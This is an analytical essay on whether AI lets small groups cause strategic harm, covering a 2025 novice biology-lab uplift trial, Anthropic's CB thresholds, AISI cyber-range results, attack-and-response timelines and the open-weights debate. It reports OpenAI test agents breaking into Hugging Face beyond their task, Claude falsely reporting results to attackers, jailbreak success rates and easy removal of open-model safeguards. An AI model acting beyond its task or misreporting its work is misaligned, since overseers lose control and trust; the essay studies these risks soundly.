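Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their developers' biological safety filters.

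Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless stand-ins, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but not how to do the tasks or which of the available materials to use. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference. AI seemed to help somewhat with individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

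Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. The estimates below are risk ratios, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| What Hong and colleagues estimated | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
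|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The claim that AI gave a 1.4-fold uplift comes from the last row. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might have made beginners anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed at a typical task to more than two and a half times as likely. The probability that AI improved their chances is 85.5%.

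The trial does not support multiplying the uplift across tasks. Doing so for three tasks would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, but the combined model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, and 2.9 lies above that estimate's interval. A risk ratio also has a ceiling that depends on how many people succeed without help. Since 55.3% of the internet group grew cells successfully, even a perfect AI could not have raised that rate more than 1.8-fold. An average over easy and hard tasks may therefore understate the effect on the hard ones.

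*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair only if "large" means well above a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time, rising to 73% if AI had tripled them.

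Five beginners in the trial, or 6.6% of those working without AI, completed the sequence. If ten beginners with the same chance of success work independently in a ready-made laboratory, the probability that at least one completes it is 1 − (1 − 0.066)^10, or about 49%. If AI makes each person 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the probability rises to about 62%. A sect with thousands of members can set many people to work, or look for graduates as Aum did, so it may gain proportionally less from AI help for beginners than someone working alone.

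### Why the models helped so little

The result surprised many people because AI had already done very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells than people who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work.

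Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer an alternative to the apparent explanation that text cannot replace experience. They read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choices that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the manual stage was 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that had made manual work look like the main difficulty.

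People who choose correctly may also be better with their hands, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with the right plan. Still, bad advice clearly accounts for part of the failure, and AI developers can reduce it faster than a beginner can gain years of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but in November 2026 they still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

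The closest newer evidence comes from biology tasks done on computers, which did not require beginners to make anything work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and sometimes did better than experts. A critical review, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy was only 5% without AI and 17% with it. (These rounded rates give a ratio nearer 3.4.)

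### Experts and longer efforts

Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial provides almost no evidence about people like Endo, who had scientific training in a neighbouring field. AI may help such people more because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, but they also need less help. Nobody has run a comparable trial to find out which effect is larger.

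The trial's eight weeks were also short compared with Aum's five years. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, so more of its members might have finished with more time. But the internet group would have had that extra time too, and AI may mainly help people start sooner. Even that would matter in the scenario, because it would reduce the preparation time *p*.

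Over a longer project, the hardest part may be deciding what to do after something fails. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which built the test. They graded the agents against the laboratory's actual decisions, although another choice might sometimes have been just as good. The result still suggests that in September 2026 AI could not yet reliably replace the experienced colleague Endo lacked.

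### Anthropic's two thresholds

Before anyone can run the ideal trial, developers have to decide what safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

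The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

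CB-1 and the laboratory trial can both be right, because the trial tested beginners with models from 2025, while CB-1 is about people with some technical background and a model from 2026. Anthropic also says that it "treats" the model as having the capability, which a cautious developer can do without proof that anyone has made a weapon with the model's help. That approach is reasonable for deciding on safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

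The second judgement is uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Mythos 5, and thought that without safeguards this model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held its September judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the September judgement, notes that the judgement depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Outsiders would find such evaluations hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also changed the definition of the threshold by August, so judgements from different months may not be comparable.

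Anthropic's safeguards protect only its own models. Guerra and her colleagues at RAND found that removing the safeguards from capable open-weight models was easy and cheap. If open models trail in biology by the same four to eight months that researchers have measured in other areas, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Opus 5.5 by some point between January and May 2027.

### Why biology is the usual example

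A chemical weapon harms the people it reaches, so a group that wants more victims has to make and deliver more of it. A contagious disease spreads by itself. If each infected person infects *R* others, then after *n* rounds of infection there are

*R*ⁿ

new cases for every original one. With *R* = 2, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round. This is why a few people might conceivably do harm on a scale that changes what states can do. Very few other weapons have this property.

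Aum worked with anthrax and botulinum toxin, neither of which normally passes from one person to another, so even a successful attack would have been local, though possibly very deadly. The sect's history is therefore evidence about how hard it is to make a biological weapon, not about how governments would cope with a deliberate pandemic.

If isolation, masks, vaccines and other measures prevent a fraction *c* of infections, each case leads to *R*(1 − *c*) new ones instead of *R*, and the outbreak shrinks once *c* is larger than 1 − 1/*R*. That threshold is 50% for *R* = 2 and 80% for *R* = 5. Early detection helps because each round of infection before the measures begin multiplies the number of cases by *R*.

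A group also cannot realistically test how well a new disease spreads without starting an outbreak, which might alert the authorities even if the disease spreads poorly. If it spreads well, the group cannot control whom it infects or stop it. This would deter most groups, since their own supporters would fall ill, but it might not have deterred Aum, because Asahara taught that only his followers would survive.

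Forecasters seem to believe that laboratory skill is only part of the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, which is well above the 2.62 at the top of the trial's interval. Nobody can check the forecast, but it is consistent with AI removing some of a long series of obstacles.

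Defenders are also adding obstacles. Guerra's team recommends four kinds of defence: controlling access to dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond quickly and identify the attacker. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes the lab's aims, so it is too early to count the lab as protection.

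## Cyber attack by AI in 2026 and how fast it was noticed

Aum Shinrikyo failed at stages that a cyber attack doesn't have, because attacking computers takes no laboratory, materials or manual skill. An AI agent, a model that operates a computer and carries out long tasks by itself, can also do the work instead of only explaining it. If a small group can use AI to make up for a lack of skilled people, we would expect to see it in cyber attacks first.

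### What models can do on their own

AISI tests AI models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step, 20-hour attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

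Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer version was better at this attack. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would account for six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

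AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The margin is hard to estimate because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time.

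In both simulated networks, the model starts with access, nobody defends the systems, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
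|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

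Twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The medians were 15.4 hours and $168. RAND's weakest class of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for five runs at the median cost.

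However, that amateur couldn't have bought the versions AISI tested, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses that starting inside a network is very different from breaking into one.

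AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results, but an alert security team might have made them much worse. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but he doesn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

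OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra earlier. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra posed a Critical cyber risk, the highest level on OpenAI's scale. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it made Astra the first model it had rated Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the general goal.

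A model rated Critical can still fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 30% on the medium ones, up from 15%.

### Twelve days in July

The best evidence of how long a real victim takes to notice an attack comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. A simulated network can't show this. Fortune (2026) took most of the following dates from OpenAI's technical report.

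| Date | What happened | Days since 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack began | 0 |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reached its height | 3 to 5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing who was responsible | 8 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data | 9 |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert | 11 |
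| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly | 13 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, reports that the company detected the attack earlier that week, so the agents had probably been at work for four or five days before Hugging Face detected them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack therefore lasted about a week.

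The scale of the attack took longer to discover. Early accounts put the number of attacking agents at one or two. In late August, seven weeks after the attack began, METR found in an independent review that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, out of some 1,200 that had exchanged messages with each other (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

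These dates help with the timing condition, *p* + *e* < *W*. Suppose that nobody notices a group acquiring its system, and that no general defence appears while the group prepares. Others can then respond only once the attack has begun. Let *r* be the time from the start of the attack to an effective response. The response window is *W* = *p* + *r*, and the condition becomes

*e* < *r*.

Under these assumptions, the attack only has to take effect before others respond, however long the preparation takes. In July, *r* was about a week if an effective response means that the victim stops the attack, and 12 days if it means that someone identifies the source. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours is far shorter than both, so an AI can break into a network and finish its work before anyone reacts. But breaking into one network isn't a strategic effect, and an attack on a whole country would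 have a much larger *e*.

A victim without Hugging Face's AI engineers would probably need more than a week. OpenAI took 12 days to find the source even though it could search its own records. No developer would have such records if a group used stolen weights. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. A few careful agents would be harder to notice than 700, but OpenAI paused some training after the breach and says it has since improved its monitoring.

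Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the breach was an accident rather than a use of AI as a weapon. If anything, it is evidence that such agents are hard to control, since OpenAI built them and could not keep them to their task. A group with less skill would presumably find that harder. This would matter to a group that wanted power, though it might not to one that wanted only destruction.

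### Attacks that somebody intended

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used Claude against about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, people made the main decisions, and a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also reported some results it had not achieved, so the attackers had to check its output. The case is better evidence than the Hugging Face breach that attackers can control an AI system, since people chose the targets and the model mostly did what they wanted. But Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the attackers used Anthropic's own service, where the company could detect them and ban their accounts.

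Several governments reported attacks in autumn 2026. The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October, confirmed four days later that it was a cyber attack, and told the public on 19 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October* (2026) reports that some of the EU's digital tools were still offline that day, four weeks after detection. The Commission's spokesman said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool.

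Canada announced on 30 November that attackers who appeared to be using AI tools had been active in its networks over several weeks (AFP, *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack*, 2026). One target was the system companies use to apply for export permits, including permits for military goods. The foreign ministry learned of that breach on 25 November and had the system back online on the 28th, according to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also had to take services offline after an attack.

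The published dates for the Commission and the Canadian permit system start with detection, so they leave out the time the attackers spent inside unnoticed. The Hugging Face timeline is a better measure of *r* because it starts with the attack.

No terrorist group is known to be behind any of these cases. The evidence points away from terrorists in the Hugging Face case and the espionage campaign, but it is weaker for the European and Canadian attacks because neither government has named a perpetrator.

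### A head start for defenders

Developers can give defenders some time by initially restricting who can use a dangerous model or its most dangerous functions. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as an alliance with rival AI developers and other companies to test cyber security. Anthropic had promoted the model as exceptionally good at finding flaws that others had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A company in the alliance could look for such flaws in its own products before attackers had an equally good tool.

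OpenAI treated Astra differently, releasing it first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use its advanced cyber functions, and other defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Before the release, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws in software that web browsers use, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Astra also found flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

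After someone reports a flaw, the maintainers have to write a fix and every user has to install it. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced its attacks on Firefox in the interval before fixes reached users.

Defenders outside these programmes can start looking for weaknesses with a model they already have. When AISI had several frontier models search a copy of its own systems, every model found problems worth fixing. A better model may still find flaws that an older one misses.

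When one developer holds back a powerful model, the delay before others have similar capability can be short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that cyber skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that catches up in general ability will have a model with similar cyber skill, even if it didn't intend to build one. Members of a private forum also gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Less than four months later, the developer of Kimi K3 had published the weights of that model, which can complete The Last Ones at least occasionally. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber attack capability during 2027.

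OpenAI relies on safeguards for the public version of Astra. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors suspicious accounts, so an attacker's true chance may be much lower. But the head start depends on all these layers working.

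How useful a few months are depends on how fast people repair their systems. Suppose that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still vulnerable is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a head start of four months and *h* = 1, about 6% remain vulnerable. With *h* = 12, which might be true of old equipment that its owner can rarely switch off, 79% remain vulnerable. These repair rates are invented, but they show why the same head start can protect a web service and do little for a factory. Some systems cannot be repaired at all because their makers no longer issue updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them effectively. A hospital with no replacement may be unable to do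 this.

Rushed fixes can also do damage. The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. But according to The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026), technical experts blamed rushed updates for halting flights across the United States for several hours, and for failures in banking and Microsoft applications. An attacker might therefore cause disruption just by making people afraid of a flaw.

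### Could a cyber attack change what states can do?

The known damage from the AI attacks of 2026 was limited or repairable. Canada restored its permit system within three days of discovering the breach, and the Commission had most of its applications back within four weeks. The agents at Hugging Face accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. On this evidence, cyber attack looks much less like a strategic weapon than contagious disease does, because an organisation with good backups can recover lost data, while deaths in an epidemic are permanent.

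The argument is weaker for attacks on physical equipment, because backups can't restore a wrecked turbine. The Paypers lists cyber attacks in 2026 that affected American water treatment plants, ships bound for the United States, and refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. It doesn't attribute them to AI, and none of them changed what a state could do. But they show that attackers can already reach machines that people depend on, and Cooling Tower suggests that AI may soon be able to attack such machines with little help.

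Damage could also spread widely because many organisations use the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands. AI reduces the labour each attack takes. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs, and a human team could hardly attack that many networks by hand.

A wide attack is harder to keep secret, however. Suppose that each victim independently has a 1% chance of noticing the intrusion early and warning everyone else. The chance that none of *n* victims does so is

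0.99^*n*,

which is 90% for ten victims, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. Once one victim has found the flaw, its maker can start on a fix for all of them. A group that wanted to disable a country would therefore have to break into a very large number of networks within a few days and do its damage almost at once. AI makes this more feasible, because many copies of a model can work at the same time. The group would still be counting on most of its targets being slow, and on the damage lasting long enough to matter.

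Such a group has its best chance against old equipment, because a warning doesn't help an owner who has no fix to install. If enough electricity or water systems had no fix, a group could cause deaths and disruption on a national scale. That could meet the strategic condition while the services were down. But the attack wouldn't give the group any means of ruling the country, and the government would probably still have its army, police and most of its territory.

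A small group might gain more by using a cyber attack to acquire a better AI system. In Zero Energy, the models had to take control of the systems where a fictional company kept its sensitive research. Stealing a frontier model is a similar task, but a leading developer probably has better defences than AISI's network did and people monitoring them. The thief would also have to copy terabytes of data unnoticed. If an open-weight model can do much of the work of the ten professionals in RAND's third class, a group could download one system and use it to steal a more powerful one.

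## Can many defenders stop one attacker? The 2015 dispute over open AI

By the time a group has a powerful AI system, many other people will probably have one too, and OpenAI's founders hoped that this would protect everybody. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that planned to share its work freely. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether that would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together they contain the few who are not. He likewise thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". But if Dr. Evil had an AI far more powerful than any other, and nothing could counteract it, he said, "then we're really in a bad place".

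Altman has since named that exception as one of the three AI scenarios that worry him most. According to Digital Trends, he fears that a "bad guy" will get superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and use it before the rest of the world has a version powerful enough to defend against it. He said this at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, News From The States reports. His example was an adversary of the United States, so he may have been thinking of governments. This fear does not contradict his answer to Levy, which assumed that defenders would have comparable systems in time.

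### Scott Alexander's objections

The writer Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought Levy had asked about the wrong villain. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give Dr. Good the lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and build the system at once, so the most careless person in the world decides how soon it gets built. Neither of them wants to do harm, so pointing out that most people are good does not answer Alexander's argument.

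Alexander also doubted that there would be time for many AIs to balance each other. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He inferred that going from a cow's intelligence to a human's, and then to superintelligence, might take little more than a larger machine. In a rise that fast, called a hard takeoff, giving everyone a copy of the first useful AI would achieve nothing, because soon afterwards nobody would control any of them.

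He used the same point against the fear of a single all-powerful user. A government that sees somebody become a quarter as powerful as itself will probably act, so an AI user could overpower it only by gaining power too fast for the government to notice. If AI can gain power that fast and still obey its user, Dr. Evil is a real danger, but publishing the research would then give him the technology he needs.

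Alexander's last objection was that Levy, Musk and Altman all talked about "using" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. If Dr. Evil managed to use one, he wrote, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because we have no right to expect that anybody will control the first superintelligence. Programs follow their code, which often differs from what the programmers meant, and a system cleverer than its programmers might resist correction. If Alexander is right, the weapon scenario is less likely but the world is no safer, because the disaster would be an accident instead of an attack.

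The evidence so far on whether people can control AI systems is mixed. People have directed them in espionage and weapons projects, but OpenAI could not keep its own agents from attacking Hugging Face. Alexander was writing about superintelligence, which nobody has built and which could be much harder to control than these systems.

His essay opens with a parable about people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household, but a badly made bomb destroys a hemisphere. Nobody could defend open release if AI were like that, but the parable assumes that one careless person with the plans can destroy everyone.

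Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted part of this argument. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), he wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He still favoured openness for the time being, partly because it attracted recruits, but expected it would later "make sense to start being less open".

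The need for hardware eventually changed Alexander's mind too. In August 2026 he declared himself neutral on open-weight models in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Someone who downloads a frontier model can use it but usually lacks the computing power to train a better one. Alexander explained that he and other critics had once pictured AI as an algorithm that, if leaked, would let anyone who had it compete with the leading developers. He estimated that closed models were about six months ahead, which would give their owners time to warn people and prepare.

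This is a good answer to the Dr. Amoral of 2015, with two qualifications. A small team can still make a downloaded model more capable without repeating its main training. And the six months only help against dangerous open systems if the closed ones are under control, which Alexander thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure.

Altman's old argument has powerful supporters. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that open models give cyber defenders more tools, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed his letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, but not for a blanket ban on open models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) also defends openness as a way to get more of the best researchers working on the dangers. More tools and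 researchers should make the defenders stronger, but this will help little if they act too late.

### Detection and response

Suppose we count the days from the moment a group acquires its system. Let *u* be the time until the attack has an irreversible effect, *d* the time until somebody detects the threat, and *r* the further time until an effective response. (Some earlier formulas used *d* and *r* differently.) First use pre-empts the response when

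*u* < *d* + *r*.

This restates the timing condition *p* + *e* < *W*. The time the group needs to prepare and attack, *p* + *e*, is now *u*, and the response window, *W*, is now *d* + *r*. The effect has to be irreversible because a government that can undo the damage still has time to respond.

Two invented cases show how much depends on detection:

| | *u* | *d* | *r* | Response arrives | Result |
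|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | 30 days | 7 days | 14 days | day 21 | defenders win by 9 days |
| Late detection | 30 days | 40 days | 100 days | day 140 | defenders are 110 days late |

In the second case, the defenders would lose even if they could respond instantly, because they don't notice the attack until ten days after its effect becomes irreversible. A disease that spread widely before doctors recognised it could cause such a delay. Giving the defenders a better AI for designing treatments would then help little unless somebody also detected the disease earlier.

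AI can shorten all three times. It shortens *u* by doing the group's research, planning its attack or writing its software. It shortens *d* by monitoring networks or medical records for anything unusual, although an attacker can also use AI to hide, which lengthens *d*. It shortens *r* by writing a software fix or proposing a vaccine, but it does much less to speed up factories, clinical trials, deliveries and political decisions.

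The physical part of defence can be slow. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States note that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They expect AI to break the assumption in American defence planning that new weapons can keep pace with science. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since a software company can sometimes issue a fix within hours.

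Equally good AI on both sides can therefore change who wins, because it favors the side with less work that AI can't speed up. Suppose that in the first case AI halves *u* to 15 days and *d* to 3.5, but cuts *r* only from 14 to 12 because most of the response is physical. The response now arrives on day 15.5, half a day too late. If instead the group needs 25 of its 30 days to obtain materials, and AI halves only the other five, *u* is 27.5 days and the defenders win by 12 days.

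Altman's many AIs would help most with *d*, because more defenders have more chances to notice an attack. They would help less with *r* if the defenders all have to wait for the same factory or decision.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more formal argument for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), though he was writing about AI systems with goals of their own rather than terrorists. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them similar influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one,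 the first player could make any opening move and then steal that strategy, but both players can't win.

Suppose a hostile AI has 1% of the world's resources and humans have the other 99%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and each group can copy whatever the AI does. If the total influence is fixed, all 100 players expect an equal share, so the humans together expect 99%. By the same reasoning, a malicious group with an obedient AI would get only a small share of the future, in proportion to its resources.

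The strategy-stealing assumption can fail in several ways. If alignment is hard, people who want a system they can trust may have to accept a weaker one, while their rival doesn't. People may also care less than the rival about the distant future and spend their resources sooner. In a discussion under the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI, objected that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano, replying to another of Dai's points, added that people might hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Dai also suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal to work towards, since the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold.

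For a group with a weapon, the most important failure of the argument about shares occurs where destroying is easier than protecting. The argument requires a fixed total, and destruction reduces the total. If one of a forest's hundred owners sets fire to it, the other 99 can copy the strategy only by burning something else. To protect the forest, they need a different strategy, such as clearing firebreaks, which may cost far more than a match. The argument is good evidence that a small group won't gradually take over the world, but much weaker evidence that one won't devastate it.

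Copying also takes time. If a group keeps its plan secret and needs to succeed only once, defenders have nothing to copy until after the attack. They can partly avoid this problem by looking for possible attacks in advance, as software companies do when they search their own products for flaws.

### When both sides invest more

People often ask whether AI favours attack or defence as though the answer were fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that it can depend on how much both sides spend. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. If neither has found them all, the attacker expects to hold

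*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero days, because each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one the defender missed. Once either side has found every flaw, further effort makes no difference.

With 100 flaws, the model gives these results:

| Effort by both sides | Zero days if efforts are equal | Zero days if the defender makes ten times the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 (each finds 10) | 0.9 (attacker finds 1, defender 10) |
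| Medium | 25 (each finds 50) | 2.5 (attacker finds 5, defender 50) |
| High | 9 (each finds 90) | 0.9 (attacker finds 9, defender 90) |
| Complete | 0 (each finds 100) | 0 (attacker finds 10, defender 100) |

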